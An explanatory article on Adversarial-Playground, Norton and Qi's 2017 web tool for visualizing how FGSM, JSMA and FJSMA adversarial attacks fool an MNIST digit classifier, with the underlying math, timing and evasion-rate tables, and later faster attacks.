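# Adversarial-Playground: Norton and Qi's 2017 web tool for showing how adversarial examples fool image classifiers

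## What the tool is and the problem it shows

Adversarial-Playground is an open-source web application that shows how small changes to a picture can make a neural network misclassify it. Andrew Norton and Yanjun Qi of the University of Virginia built it in 2017. The user chooses a handwritten digit, an attack method and an attack strength, and the tool displays the altered digit beside the original. Under each image, a bar chart shows the network's score for every digit from 0 to 9. The screenshot in their paper on the tool, *Adversarial-Playground* (2017), shows an altered digit that still looks like a 6 but that the network classifies as a 5.

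### Adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The program receives a greyscale picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A neural network passes these numbers through several layers of weighted sums to produce one score per class, using weights that come from training on labelled pictures. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so people usually read them as likelihoods, although a score of 0.97 for "6" does not mean that the network is right about such pictures 97 times in 100.

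An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues. For every picture they tried, on every network, they found a near-identical one that the network got wrong. One of their networks misread 1.64% of new handwritten digits and none of the digits it had trained on. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changes averaging 0.058 per pixel made it misread every training digit. Random noise of 0.3 per pixel, about five times as strong, made it misread only 5% of them. The direction of the change evidently matters far more than its size. Some of the altered pictures also fooled networks trained separately, even on other data.

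Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness to the way small changes add up in a weighted sum over an image's pixels. If each of n pixels changes by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum rises by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. The effect grows with the number of pixels, although no pixel changes by more than ε, and even a small image of a digit has 784 pixels. Their attack based on this idea, the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), is one of the three in the tool. With ε = 0.25, it made a simple one-layer classifier misread 99.9% of test digits and a deeper network misread 89.4%.

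A change of a quarter of the brightness range is noticeable. Norton and Qi describe adversarial examples as the product of "imperceptible modifications to pixel values", which is fair for many photographs but not for digits altered this much. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the setting by pointing out that nearly all the pixels in these digits are either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits easily.

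Image classifiers are still vulnerable to these attacks. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used four networks trained to resist them. Even the best network's accuracy on photographs fell from 79.7% to 62.3% when an attack could change each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range.

### Targets and distances

A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong class, such as a 6 that should pass for a 5. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. Norton and Qi put both into formulas. Write x for the seed image (the unaltered picture from which an attack starts), X for the set of all possible pictures, f(s) for the class that the classifier assigns to a picture s, y for the target class and ‖x − s‖ for the distance between two pictures. The targeted adversarial example x′ is then

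x′ = arg min { ‖x − s‖ : s ∈ X, f(s) = y }

In words: of all the pictures that the classifier assigns to the target class, take the one nearest to the seed. For an untargeted attack only the condition changes:

x′ = arg min { ‖x − s‖ : s ∈ X, f(s) ≠ f(x) }

This is the nearest picture for which the classifier gives any answer other than the one it gave for the seed.

Finding the exact nearest picture, as both formulas require, is hard in general, as Szegedy and colleagues noted of their own version. In practice, an attack returns a picture that is close but may not be the nearest. The formulas also don't measure whether a person would still see a 6. They use closeness as a substitute, and a close picture isn't guaranteed to look like a 6.

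The untargeted formula compares the classifier's answer for the altered image with its answer for the seed, not with the true digit. This matters for one of the 11 seed images that Norton and Qi supply by default, which are one of each digit plus a 9 that the network misclassifies before any attack. An untargeted attack that changed the network's answer for this extra image to "9" would satisfy the formula by correcting the mistake.

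How near is near depends on the norm, the rule for measuring distance. Take a picture of only two pixels, with brightness 0.2 and 0.5, and alter it in two ways:

| Altered picture | Change to each pixel | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.9) | +0.3, +0.4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.2, 1.0) | 0, +0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

L0 counts the pixels that changed. The field calls it a norm, although strictly speaking it isn't one. L2 is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the first row gives √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. The two alterations are equally large under L2, but the change to (0.2, 1.0) is smaller under L0 and the change to (0.5, 0.9) is smaller under L∞.

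The choice of norm affects what a user sees. An attack that keeps L∞ small may change every pixel, which leaves a haze over the whole digit. An attack that keeps L0 small may turn only a few pixels fully black or white. The tool's FGSM attack uses L∞, and its two L0 attacks are the Jacobian Saliency Map Approach (JSMA) and FJSMA, a faster variant that Norton and Qi devised. The tool has no attack for L2, the norm that Szegedy and colleagues used.

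### The digits and the network

All the pictures in the tool come from MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each is a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 possible brightness levels. The seed images come from the test set, so the network has never trained on them.

The tool attacks a convolutional neural network. The network's early layers slide small grids of weights across the picture rather than giving each pixel its own weight, so the same grid can respond to a slanting stroke, for example, wherever it occurs. Later layers combine these responses into scores. Networks of this kind do very well at recognising images. Norton and Qi call theirs state-of-the-art, though it comes from a tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's software library for neural networks. Their code includes the trained network.

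Szegedy and colleagues had MNIST results only for networks simpler than convolutional ones, but a convolutional design does not by itself protect a network. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that, under mild conditions, a convolutional network with random weights very probably has an adversarial example about as close to a given input as one can be. A single step along the gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest, reaches it. Their theorem concerns untrained networks, so it applies to a trained digit classifier only by analogy.

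### From student project to symposium

The tool began as Norton's capstone, a student research project under Qi. The code repository, *Adversarial DNN Playground* (2017), dates from 7 April 2017, and its last recorded change came in May 2023. Norton and Qi posted a first paper on 6 June 2017, subtitled "A Visualization Suite for Adversarial Sample Generation", and a revision with new measurements on 16 June. On 1 August they posted a four-page version with a new subtitle, "A Visualization Suite Showing How Adversarial Examples Fool Deep Learning". That version appeared at VizSec, the IEEE Symposium on Visualization for Cyber Security, in Phoenix on 2 October 2017. VRVis' calendar entry, *The 14th IEEE Symposium on Visualization for Cyber Security*, lists a submission deadline of 18 July and a decision date of 15 August, so the August version presumably went online during review.

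The intended audience changed along with the title. In June, Norton and Qi wrote for "machine learning practitioners and users". In the August abstract, they list security experts first, which suits the symposium, and add a promise that non-experts will understand why an adversarial example can fool a classifier.

### The model: TensorFlow Playground

Norton's stated goal was to do for attacks what TensorFlow Playground does for neural networks in general. TensorFlow Playground is a Google web page where visitors build and train a small network without writing code. As *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017) explains, the visitor chooses one of four artificial sets of points in a plane, sets the number of layers and units, and presses "play". During training, a coloured map shows how the network divides the plane, and a smaller map inside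 each unit shows what that unit responds to. Every choice is quick to make and easy to undo, which Smilkov and colleagues regard as the way to build intuition.

Norton and Qi kept TensorFlow Playground's web page, controls and invitation to experiment, but their users change the input to an already trained network instead of changing the network itself. Each input in TensorFlow Playground is only two numbers, so the tool can plot every possible input in one square and show exactly where one class ends and the other begins. A digit image in Adversarial-Playground is 784 numbers, too many to plot this way, so users see the image before and after the change but not the class boundary it crossed.

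The August paper's citation for TensorFlow Playground points to the wrong work, *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), in which Jason Yosinski and colleagues present software for watching the inner units of a trained image network respond to pictures. The mistake may have occurred because Smilkov and colleagues did not post their TensorFlow Playground paper, dated 17 May 2016, as a preprint until 12 August 2017, eleven days after Norton and Qi's last version.

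### The claim to be first

Norton and Qi write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first visualization platform to show how adversarial examples arise and how they fool a deep network. But several similar projects existed by mid-2017.

Interactive visualizations of neural networks were already popular. The credits on TensorFlow Playground's page, *Tinker With a Neural Network Right Here in Your Browser*, list Andrej Karpathy's demonstrations of networks training in the browser and Chris Olah's illustrated essays as influences. Smilkov and colleagues describe these visualizations as letting people watch a network learn, and do not mention attacks. Pictures of adversarial examples were also common. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues printed the original image, the magnified difference and the altered image side by side, but readers cannot adjust a printed figure.

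Code for making adversarial examples also existed. The best-known library was cleverhans, from which Norton and Qi took FGSM and JSMA. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) presents it as a set of standard implementations that let developers train more robust models and researchers compare results fairly. Its user calls a function from a program and gets back an array of numbers. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (Kumar and Mehta, July 2017) listed the field's software as cleverhans, textfool, AdversariaLib, ALFASVMLib and deep-pwning. All five are code libraries or frameworks, not visual tools for newcomers.

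Hohman, Kahng and colleagues' survey *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018) also supports the claim. They searched journals, conferences, workshops, preprints and research blogs for ways of visualizing deep networks, and they call Norton's tool "a great first start" on adversarial attacks. Neither survey was designed to establish which tool came first, and both could easily have missed a demonstration on a course page. Still, the claim looks sound if it means the first published interactive tool devoted to adversarial examples.

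In their closing section, Norton and Qi broaden the claim further, calling the tool the first visualization-focused package for "adversarial machine learning". That field also includes attacks that corrupt a model's training data, which the tool does not cover, and there is less evidence that it was first across the whole field. Even the narrower claim slightly overstates one point, since the user sees the finished adversarial example but not the steps that produced it.

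## Running an attack and reading the result

### One session

The user first picks one of the three attacks in the navigation bar at the top of the page. The other controls are in a panel on the right: a slider for the attack's strength, the 11 seed images and, for JSMA and FJSMA, the target class. The third attack, FGSM, is untargeted.

Suppose the user wants the network to classify a 6 as a 5, as in the screenshot. When the user selects the 6, it appears immediately on the left, above a bar chart of the network's scores. The tool can show these without running the network because it stores each seed image with its scores. The user then sets the target to 5 and clicks "Generate Adversarial Sample". (In Norton and Qi's June 2017 paper, the button is labeled "Update Model", which is confusing because the tool never changes the model.) The server runs the attack, and the altered digit appears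 between the seed image and the controls, with its own bar chart. Below the controls, the tool prints the class the network assigns to the altered digit.

The two charts contain most of the information. If the attack has worked, the tallest bar is at 6 in the seed's chart and at 5 in the adversarial image's chart. The other bars show which digits came close, which the printed label leaves out. Moving the mouse over a pixel shows its value, so the user can compare the same spot in both images and see how much the attack changed it.

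Each result concerns one picture and one network. In *FGSM Explainer*, a paper on a later tool from the University of Waterloo, Guo, Tse and colleagues object that Adversarial-Playground does not make clear what an attack does to several images or models. To find out whether 6s are unusually easy to turn into 5s, a user has to repeat the attack on other 6s, and the default set has only one. Users who run their own copy can add more by listing the MNIST pictures they want in a small file, running a script that classifies them, and moving the results into the tool's folders. In *AdversarialDNN-Playground*, the command Norton gives for running the script, json_gen.py, names the list instead, so it does not work as printed.

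### When an attack fails

Clicking the button does not always produce an adversarial example. When FGSM fails, the user sees an altered digit with the same label as before. A targeted attack fails whenever the final label is not the target, even if the label has changed. For example, if the target is 5 and the network labels an altered 6 as an 8, the attack has fooled the network but missed its target. The bar chart shows how close 5 came to being the final label.

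Attacks often fail. Norton and Qi ran the cleverhans version of JSMA on the 10,000 MNIST test digits. It failed on 34.2% of them when it could change up to 10% of the pixels, on 17.6% at a limit of 15% and on 12.1% at 25%. A failed JSMA picture tends to look worse than a successful one, because the attack usually keeps changing pixels until it reaches the limit. The cleverhans function returns whether it reached the target and how many pixels it changed, according to Papernot, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *cleverhans v1.0.0*. Norton and Qi don't mention either value when they describe the screen, so a user has to judge success from the label.

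The 9 that the network misreads before any attack shows that a wrong label under an altered digit does not prove that the attack had any effect. The user can also try to correct the network's reading of this 9, most directly by running JSMA with "9" as the target. FGSM moves the image away from whichever digit it treats as the right answer, so it may remove the mistake if that digit is the network's own wrong answer, but will probably make it worse if that digit is "9".

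### FGSM: one small step for every pixel

FGSM computes the altered image with a single formula:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the seed image, a list of 784 values between 0 (blank background) and 1 (full ink), and x′ is the altered image. J is the loss, which training reduces, and it is large when the network, with weights θ, gives a low score to the label y. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel's value increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate (+1, −1, or 0 if the rate is zero), and ε is the step size, which the user sets as the attack's strength.

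FGSM leaves the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase the same loss that the weights were trained to reduce. One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all 784 pixels, and the attack takes only one step.

If ε = 0.25, a pixel at 0.30 with a negative derivative drops to 0.05. A pixel at 0.90 with a positive derivative rises to 1.15, which is not a valid brightness, so clipping brings it back to 1, a net change of only 0.10. Clipping is optional in cleverhans, and Norton and Qi's formula leaves it out, but it has a large effect on digits because most of their pixels are close to 0 or 1. With clipping, a blank pixel with a negative derivative stays blank, while one with a positive derivative turns light grey. The background therefore becomes a patchy grey, and parts of the strokes become paler.

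The size of each derivative doesn't affect how far its pixel moves. Pixels with derivatives of 0.03 and 0.002 both move by the full ε, because L∞ distance measures only the largest change and moving the other pixels just as far doesn't increase it. The cleverhans v1.0.0 report prints the formula without the sign function, presumably by mistake. With that formula and ε = 0.25, the two pixels would move by only 0.0075 and 0.0005.

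Raising ε makes a wrong answer more likely and the change easier to see. PyTorch's tutorial on FGSM, which also attacks an MNIST classifier, advises against going above 1, the full range of brightness. For teaching, the useful range ends well before that. At ε = 0.25, fully inked pixels stay at 0.75 or more and blank ones at 0.25 or less, so the digit keeps its shape. At ε = 0.5, both can reach 0.5, so the attack can erase parts of the digit, and a wrong answer is then little evidence of a flaw in the network.

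FGSM doesn't check whether the network's prediction has changed, so a low ε may not fool the network, and a high ε may change the image more than necessary. The user finds the smallest ε that works by moving the slider and running the attack again. A tall bar over the wrong digit is normal with this attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked their deeper network at ε = 0.25, its wrong predictions had an average score of 97.6%.

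### JSMA: two pixels at a time

JSMA works in rounds and checks the network's answer after each one:

1. Compute the derivative of each of the ten class scores with respect to each of the 784 pixels. This table of 7,840 numbers is the Jacobian that gives the attack its name.
2. Score every pair of available pixels by how far changing both would raise the target class and lower the others.
3. Push both pixels of the best pair all the way to 1 (or to 0, in the version that lowers values) and remove them from the search.
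4. Stop if the network now gives the target class, if the number of changed pixels has reached the limit Υ, or if no pixels are left. Otherwise, start again at step 1.

With Υ = 10%, the limit is 78.4 of the 784 pixels. At two pixels per round, that allows 39 pairs, or 78 pixels. The attack recomputes the derivatives every round because each change to the picture alters them. It never undoes an earlier change, so it may use more pixels than necessary.

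JSMA scores a pair of pixels as −α·β, where α is the sum of the two pixels' derivatives for the target class and β is the sum of their derivatives for the nine other classes. In the version Norton and Qi print, a pair qualifies only if α is negative and β is positive.

Suppose only three pixels are left. Pixel a has a derivative of −0.5 for the target class and 0.1 for the other classes together. Pixels b and c each have −0.4 and 0.6.

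| Pair | α | β | Score −α·β |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | −0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| a and c | −0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| b and c | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0.96 |

JSMA picks pixels b and c, although a has the strongest effect of any single pixel on the target class. Pixel a has little effect on the other classes, and multiplying α by β favours pairs that affect both the target class and the others.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced JSMA in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), where they also explain why it scores pixels in pairs. Very few single pixels both raise the target class's output and lower the other classes' outputs, but one pixel can offset a small flaw in another. In their example, which raises pixel values, the first pixel has derivatives of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the others, and the second has −0.5 and −6. The first fails on its own because it would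 slightly raise the other classes' outputs, and the second because it would slightly lower the target's. Together they give α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, for a score of 26.55. Larger groups would offer more combinations but take longer to search.

The derivatives in these examples cannot come from the values in the tool's bar charts. Those values add up to 1, so the other classes together lose exactly what the target gains. β would therefore always equal −α, and the score would reduce to α². Papernot and colleagues take the derivatives one layer earlier, where the ten values have no fixed sum, and report better results.

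### Which way the signs point

When α is negative, lowering the two pixels raises the target's score. Norton and Qi's conditions, α < 0 and β > 0, therefore suit an attack that lowers pixel values, which erases ink on these digits. An attack that adds ink needs α > 0 and β < 0. The score −α·β is positive in both cases, but none of the three pairs in the table meets the conditions for adding ink.

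In their June paper, Norton and Qi present the conditions for lowering pixels as the algorithm that Papernot and colleagues used. But Papernot and colleagues give pseudocode for raising pixels, with the conditions α > 0 and β < 0, and describe the lowering version separately, with the signs reversed. The example in a cleverhans tutorial on JSMA also raises pixels.

Norton and Qi do not specify which direction the tool uses. The printed signs may be a mistake, but they are the same in both papers and in the step that FJSMA adds. A user can tell the direction from the altered digit, which will have new specks of ink if the tool raises pixel values and gaps in its strokes if it lowers them.

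These signs are easy to get wrong. A later version of the JSMA code in cleverhans selects pixels by the correct conditions for each direction, but when it should lower pixel values, it subtracts a step that is already negative and so raises them.

### How well JSMA worked in 2015

Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA on LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits. They took 30,000 MNIST digits and tried to turn each into all nine other digits by adding ink, 270,000 attempts in all, with Υ = 14.5%. The attack succeeded 97.10% of the time, and the successful pictures differed from their seeds in 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 of the 784. In a smaller run of 9,000 attempts that erased ink, the success rate was 64.7%, though the changes seemed harder to see. Norton and Qi's success rate of 82.4% at Υ = 15% falls between these two, but they used a different network, so the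 comparison is not enough to determine whether they added or erased ink.

The 1s, 7s and 9s were much easier to turn into other digits than the 0s, 2s and 8s. The easy targets were 0, 8 and 9, while 1 and 7 were very hard to reach. If the tool's network behaves the same way, turning a 7 into an 8 is a good first attempt, and trying to turn a 0 into a 1 is a good way to see an attack fail.

Papernot and colleagues also asked 349 people online to read original and altered digits. People read 95.3% of the original digits correctly, about 90% when the attack had changed up to 112 pixels (14.29%), and only 71% beyond that. These results support the claim that people can usually still read an altered digit. They don't support Papernot and colleagues' conclusion that humans cannot perceive the changes, because participants had to name the digit, not say whether someone had tampered with it, and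 specks of full ink on a blank background are easy to notice. A user who sets Υ to 20% or 25% allows changes beyond the point where reading became unreliable.

*Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) introduced one variant of the attack that doesn't require a target class and another that also doesn't require specifying whether to increase or decrease pixel values. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) presented a faster version in *FastJSMA*.

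### The two attacks side by side

A learner who runs both attacks on the same image of a 6 can count the specks or gaps that JSMA leaves, but no single pixel stands out in the haze that FGSM adds. JSMA's specks can look like part of a digit. When Papernot and colleagues ran JSMA on a blank image, the images it produced for 0, 2, 3 and 5 were clearly recognizable as those digits.

The bar charts may also differ. JSMA stops as soon as the target class has the highest score, so that score may be only slightly above the next digit's. FGSM always takes its full step, so the wrong digit can score much higher than the others.

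The slider is the easiest part to misread because its percentage means something different for each attack. At 25%, FGSM moves every pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, while JSMA can completely change up to a quarter of the pixels. Raising the FGSM strength, ε, nearly always changes the picture, but raising the JSMA strength, Υ, changes it only if the attack had reached its pixel limit at the lower setting. For example, if JSMA makes the classifier read a 6 as a 5 after changing 16 pairs of pixels, the picture is the same at Υ = 10% and Υ = 25%.

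## Making the attacks fast enough for live use

FGSM needs only one backward pass through the network, but JSMA may run for dozens of rounds while the user waits for the result. Most of the tool's design choices are meant to shorten that wait.

### A web page with a server behind it

Norton and Qi built a web page rather than a desktop program so that visitors would not have to install anything. They hoped this would attract people with only a casual interest in the subject. In TensorFlow Playground, the visitor's browser does all the computing in JavaScript, so a small server can serve many people. Norton and Qi judged that approach too slow for attacks, because people usually attack larger and deeper networks than those in TensorFlow Playground.

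In Adversarial-Playground, the browser sends the user's settings to a server, which runs the attack in Python and TensorFlow on a graphics processor and returns the result. This lets even a weak laptop display attacks that it would be slow to compute itself. However, someone has to keep the server running, and each visitor's clicks add to its load. Anyone without access to a hosted copy has to install Python, TensorFlow and the tool.

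Using Python and TensorFlow would also make it easy to add other researchers' code, since many already wrote their attacks in TensorFlow. Norton and Qi kept the network and the attacks separate from the code for the page, so anyone running a copy can replace the network or the attacks.

A new attack also has to be fast. The first additions Norton and Qi suggest are the attacks in Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which they expected to be much slower. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) cites the L0 version of Carlini and Wagner's attack as 20 times slower than JSMA on small images. JSMA takes about 0.75 seconds per digit at Υ = 15%, so the L0 attack would take about 15 seconds.

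In June, Norton and Qi proposed computing the results of slow attacks in advance. This could have worked for JSMA too. The 11 default seed images have nine possible targets each, which makes only 99 cases. JSMA changes the same pixels in the same order whatever the limit Υ, so one recorded run per case would cover every position of the slider. Computing each result on demand, however, still works when someone swaps in another network or other digits.

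Using MNIST also saves time, though it limits learners to simple grey pictures. Norton and Qi rejected two collections of colour photographs, CIFAR and ImageNet, because attacks on larger images take longer. A digit consists of 784 values, a CIFAR picture has 3,072, and the ImageNet network that Carlini and Wagner attacked takes 268,203. The increase slows JSMA most because it scores pairs of values, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the image size. A CIFAR picture has about 15 times as many pairs as a digit. For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner estimated 2³⁶ operations per round, about 69 billion, and recorded JSMA as failing every time.

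### Drawing the picture in the browser

In Norton and Qi's prototype, the server also drew the images, using matplotlib, a Python plotting library. It saved each image to disk as a file of about 20 kB and gave the browser an address to fetch it from. In the finished tool, the server sends the 784 pixel values and the 10 class scores, and Plotly, a JavaScript library, draws the digit and the bar chart in the browser. Even at ten characters each, the numbers take up about 8 kB of text. They arrive in the server's reply, so the browser needs no second request, and image files no longer fill up the server's disk.

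Norton and Qi timed both versions with various seed images and targets. They averaged between 10 and 16 runs, depending on the attack.

| Where the tool draws the images | Server response | Image download | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the server | 4,472 ms | 350 ms | 4,821 ms |
| In the browser | 3,335 ms | none | 3,335 ms |

The change saved about 1.5 seconds, or 31%. Most of the saving, 1,137 ms, was in server time, partly because the server no longer had to draw pictures and write them to disk. The shorter download saved only 350 ms, though Norton and Qi stress in the June abstract that the tool sends less data.

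The true gain is probably a little smaller, because the total for the browser version includes only the server's response time and omits the time Plotly takes to draw the picture. The drawing time should be short for 784 squares and a few bars. Norton and Qi don't report how much the runs varied.

### FJSMA: a shorter search for pairs

In each round, JSMA scores every pair of available pixels and changes the best pair. Norton and Qi say this search is the slowest part of the attack. Papernot and colleagues had also found that building the table of pixel scores took the most computing in their program, although each picture still took less than a second.

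FJSMA leaves the rest of JSMA alone and shortens the search:

1. Rank the available pixels by their derivative for the target class, with the most helpful first. In the version that Norton and Qi print, which lowers pixel values, the most negative derivatives come first.
2. Keep the top k pixels.
3. Score only those pairs whose first pixel is among the top k. The second can be any other available pixel.

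A pixel with a strong effect on the target class makes α large, so the score −α·β is likely to be large too. FJSMA misses the best pair of pixels only if both pixels rank outside the top k.

For a full image of 784 pixels, JSMA's loop goes through 784 × 783 = 613,872 ordered pairs. With k at 15% of the pixels, rounded up to 118, FJSMA goes through 118 × 783 = 92,394, less than a sixth as many. A pair's score is the same in either order, so the JSMA loop as printed scores each pair twice. Scoring each pair once would have halved the work without skipping any.

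The three-pixel example from the account of JSMA shows how the shortcut can miss the best pair. Pixel a has the strongest derivative for the target class, −0.5, while b and c have −0.4 each. With k = 1, the first pixel has to be a, so FJSMA evaluates only a with b and a with c, which both score 0.63. It skips the best pair, b with c, which scores 0.96. With k = 2, the top group also includes either b or c, so FJSMA finds the best pair.

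FJSMA takes its name from Apriori, an algorithm for finding items that often occur together, such as products in shopping baskets. Apriori discards a combination once any part of it is too rare. This never removes a common combination, because a combination cannot occur more often than its parts. FJSMA can miss the best pair of pixels, because two pixels with moderate derivatives for the target can still form that pair.

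### When the shortcut loses nothing

Whether FJSMA can miss the best pair depends on which of the network's outputs it uses. The network first computes ten raw scores, called logits, which can be any size. A final step, the softmax, turns them into ten values that add up to 1, which the tool shows in its bar charts. Carlini and Wagner call the version of JSMA that uses logits JSMA-Z and the version that uses softmax values JSMA-F.

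Suppose the attack uses the softmax values. Write F_j for the value of class j and t for the target. A change to any pixel X_i cannot alter the sum of the ten values, so their derivatives cancel:

∂F_t/∂X_i + Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂X_i = 0

Summed over a pair of pixels, this gives β = −α, as already mentioned for the bar-chart values, and a score of α². Because the printed version requires α to be negative, the best pair is the two pixels with the most negative derivatives for the target. The first of these is in the top group even at k = 1, so FJSMA always finds a best pair.

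In the example, the other classes' derivatives would have to be 0.5 for a and 0.4 for both b and c. The pair a and b would score 0.81 and the pair b and c only 0.64, so a now belongs in the best pair. No pair search is needed, because one pass through the 784 derivatives finds the two strongest.

With logits, the sum is not fixed, so β can differ from −α and the shortcut can miss the best pair. Norton and Qi's test suggests that this happened, because FJSMA succeeded more often as k increased. With softmax values, k should have made no difference, apart from ties and rounding errors.

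### The test on 10,000 digits

Norton and Qi ran both attacks on all 10,000 MNIST test digits, using the tool's network. Each cell below shows the evasion rate (the share of digits that the attack turned into successful adversarial examples) and the average time per example.

| Attack | Υ = 10% | Υ = 15% | Υ = 20% | Υ = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 65.8%, 0.606 s | 82.4%, 0.745 s | 86.7%, 0.807 s | 87.9%, 0.803 s |
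| FJSMA, k = 10% | 58.3%, 0.411 s | 77.7%, 0.468 s | 82.3%, 0.490 s | 82.6%, 0.485 s |
| FJSMA, k = 15% | 61.3%, 0.414 s | 81.6%, 0.473 s | 86.7%, 0.483 s | 87.1%, 0.484 s |
| FJSMA, k = 20% | 63.3%, 0.415 s | 83.3%, 0.466 s | 87.8%, 0.482 s | 88.7%, 0.483 s |
| FJSMA, k = 30% | 63.8%, 0.415 s | 84.4%, 0.464 s | 89.6%, 0.490 s | 90.1%, 0.485 s |

The abstract says that FJSMA was twice as fast as JSMA. In the table it is between 1.46 and 1.67 times as fast.

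Norton and Qi also write that k can be as low as 15% without loss of effectiveness. That is about right when Υ is 15% or more, where the two attacks' evasion rates differ by at most 0.8 percentage points. But at Υ = 10%, FJSMA trails by 4.5 points with k = 15% and by 2 points with k = 30%. A poor choice of pixels presumably matters most when the attack can change only a few, which is also when the altered digit looks most like the original.

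It is less clear that the shorter search made FJSMA faster. Raising k from 10% to 30% triples the number of pairs searched, yet the time hardly changes. Norton and Qi attribute this to the small size of MNIST images, saying that the search takes up little of the total time. If so, JSMA's full search, which covers only about three times as many pairs as k = 30%, should not take much longer either. At Υ = 10%, tripling the pairs added 0.004 seconds. At that rate, a full search would bring the total to about 0.43 seconds, but JSMA took 0.606 seconds.

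Much of the difference may therefore come from the code. The test compared the cleverhans implementation of JSMA with Norton and Qi's own FJSMA program. Their June paper describes the two as similarly written, but the evasion rates suggest that they differed in more than the search. Norton and Qi expected FJSMA's results to approach JSMA's as k grew. Instead, FJSMA overtakes JSMA at k = 20% for every Υ above 10%, and its evasion rate is higher still at k = 30%. They call this curious and attribute it to "implementation details", but they do not apply the same explanation to the speed.

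The table reports FJSMA only up to k = 30%. A run at k = 100% would have settled the matter, because FJSMA would then search the same pairs as JSMA.

Norton and Qi also claim that FJSMA scales better to large images. They give JSMA's search time as Θ(M²), which grows with the square of the number of pixels M, and FJSMA's as Θ(M·k), where k is a small constant. FJSMA's search time doubles when the number of pixels doubles only if k stays the same, but in their test they set k as a percentage of the pixels. With k = 0.15M, the search time is proportional to 0.15M², which is smaller than M² but still quadratic. For a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 values, setting k to 15% means searching about 1.4 million pairs per round, compared with about 360,000 for a constant k of 118. Norton and Qi did not test whether so small a k would still find good pairs in a larger image.

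FJSMA saves the user 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per example, at most about a tenth of the 3.3 seconds that the whole response took in the rendering test. The comparison is rough because the rendering test averaged a few individual requests through the web page, whereas the FJSMA test ran the attacks on thousands of digits in a batch. Still, the slowest JSMA average in Norton and Qi's table is only 0.8 seconds, even though they say that generating the adversarial example takes up most of the time. That leaves about 2.5 seconds of the server's time unexplained. If the server prepared the network again for each request, for instance, keeping it ready would have saved far more time than FJSMA did.

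### Faster attacks since 2017

Later versions of cleverhans still searched every pair of pixels but scored all the pairs at once. The code adds the list of 784 derivatives to itself as a row and a column, which gives a 784 × 784 table of sums. It scores the whole table, sets invalid pairs to zero and picks the highest score. The amount of arithmetic still grows with the square of the image size, but TensorFlow handles large arrays quickly. Combey and colleagues report that the cleverhans JSMA made nine MNIST examples in two seconds on a laptop with two processor cores. That is about 0.22 seconds per example, half the time FJSMA needed in 2017, though on a different network and computer.

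The table's size becomes a problem with larger images. For a 224 × 224 pixel colour photograph, it would have about 23 billion entries and take up roughly 90 GB at four bytes each. Gao and colleagues, whose graphics card had 24 GB of memory, could not run JSMA on such photographs.

FastJSMA, an attack published at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2025, does not search for pairs of pixels. It computes two gradients, one for lowering the score of the image's current class and one for raising the scores of the others. It rescales the gradients, adds them together, and uses the result to change one pixel at a time. It also tries several likely wrong classes as targets and stops at the first that works.

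| Images | Attack | Success rate | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | JSMA, untargeted | 43.79% | 11.8 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | FastJSMA | 43.98% | 0.34 ms |
| CIFAR-100 | JSMA, untargeted | 43.87% | 61.2 ms |
| CIFAR-100 | FastJSMA | 45.30% | 0.75 ms |
| ImageNet | FastJSMA | 54.89% | 7.9 ms |

FastJSMA was about 35 times as fast as JSMA on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and 81 times as fast on CIFAR-100, which has 100. The success rates look low compared with Norton and Qi's because the attacks could change only 8 of a CIFAR picture's 1,024 pixels. They are also for an easier task, since FastJSMA is untargeted. It therefore could not replace FJSMA for a user who wants the network to classify a 6 as a 5. FastJSMA does not build on FJSMA despite the similar name, and Gao and colleagues do not cite Norton and Qi.

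Other developers ran the attack in the browser, an approach Norton and Qi had rejected as too slow. Jason Lin and Dilara Soylu, students at Georgia Tech, released AdVis.js in October 2018. It runs FGSM on photographs that users can upload (Lin and Soylu, 2018). When the user moves the strength slider, the scores update immediately, along with a heatmap of the regions that matter most to the network's answer. The network is MobileNet, which is compact but distinguishes 1,000 classes.

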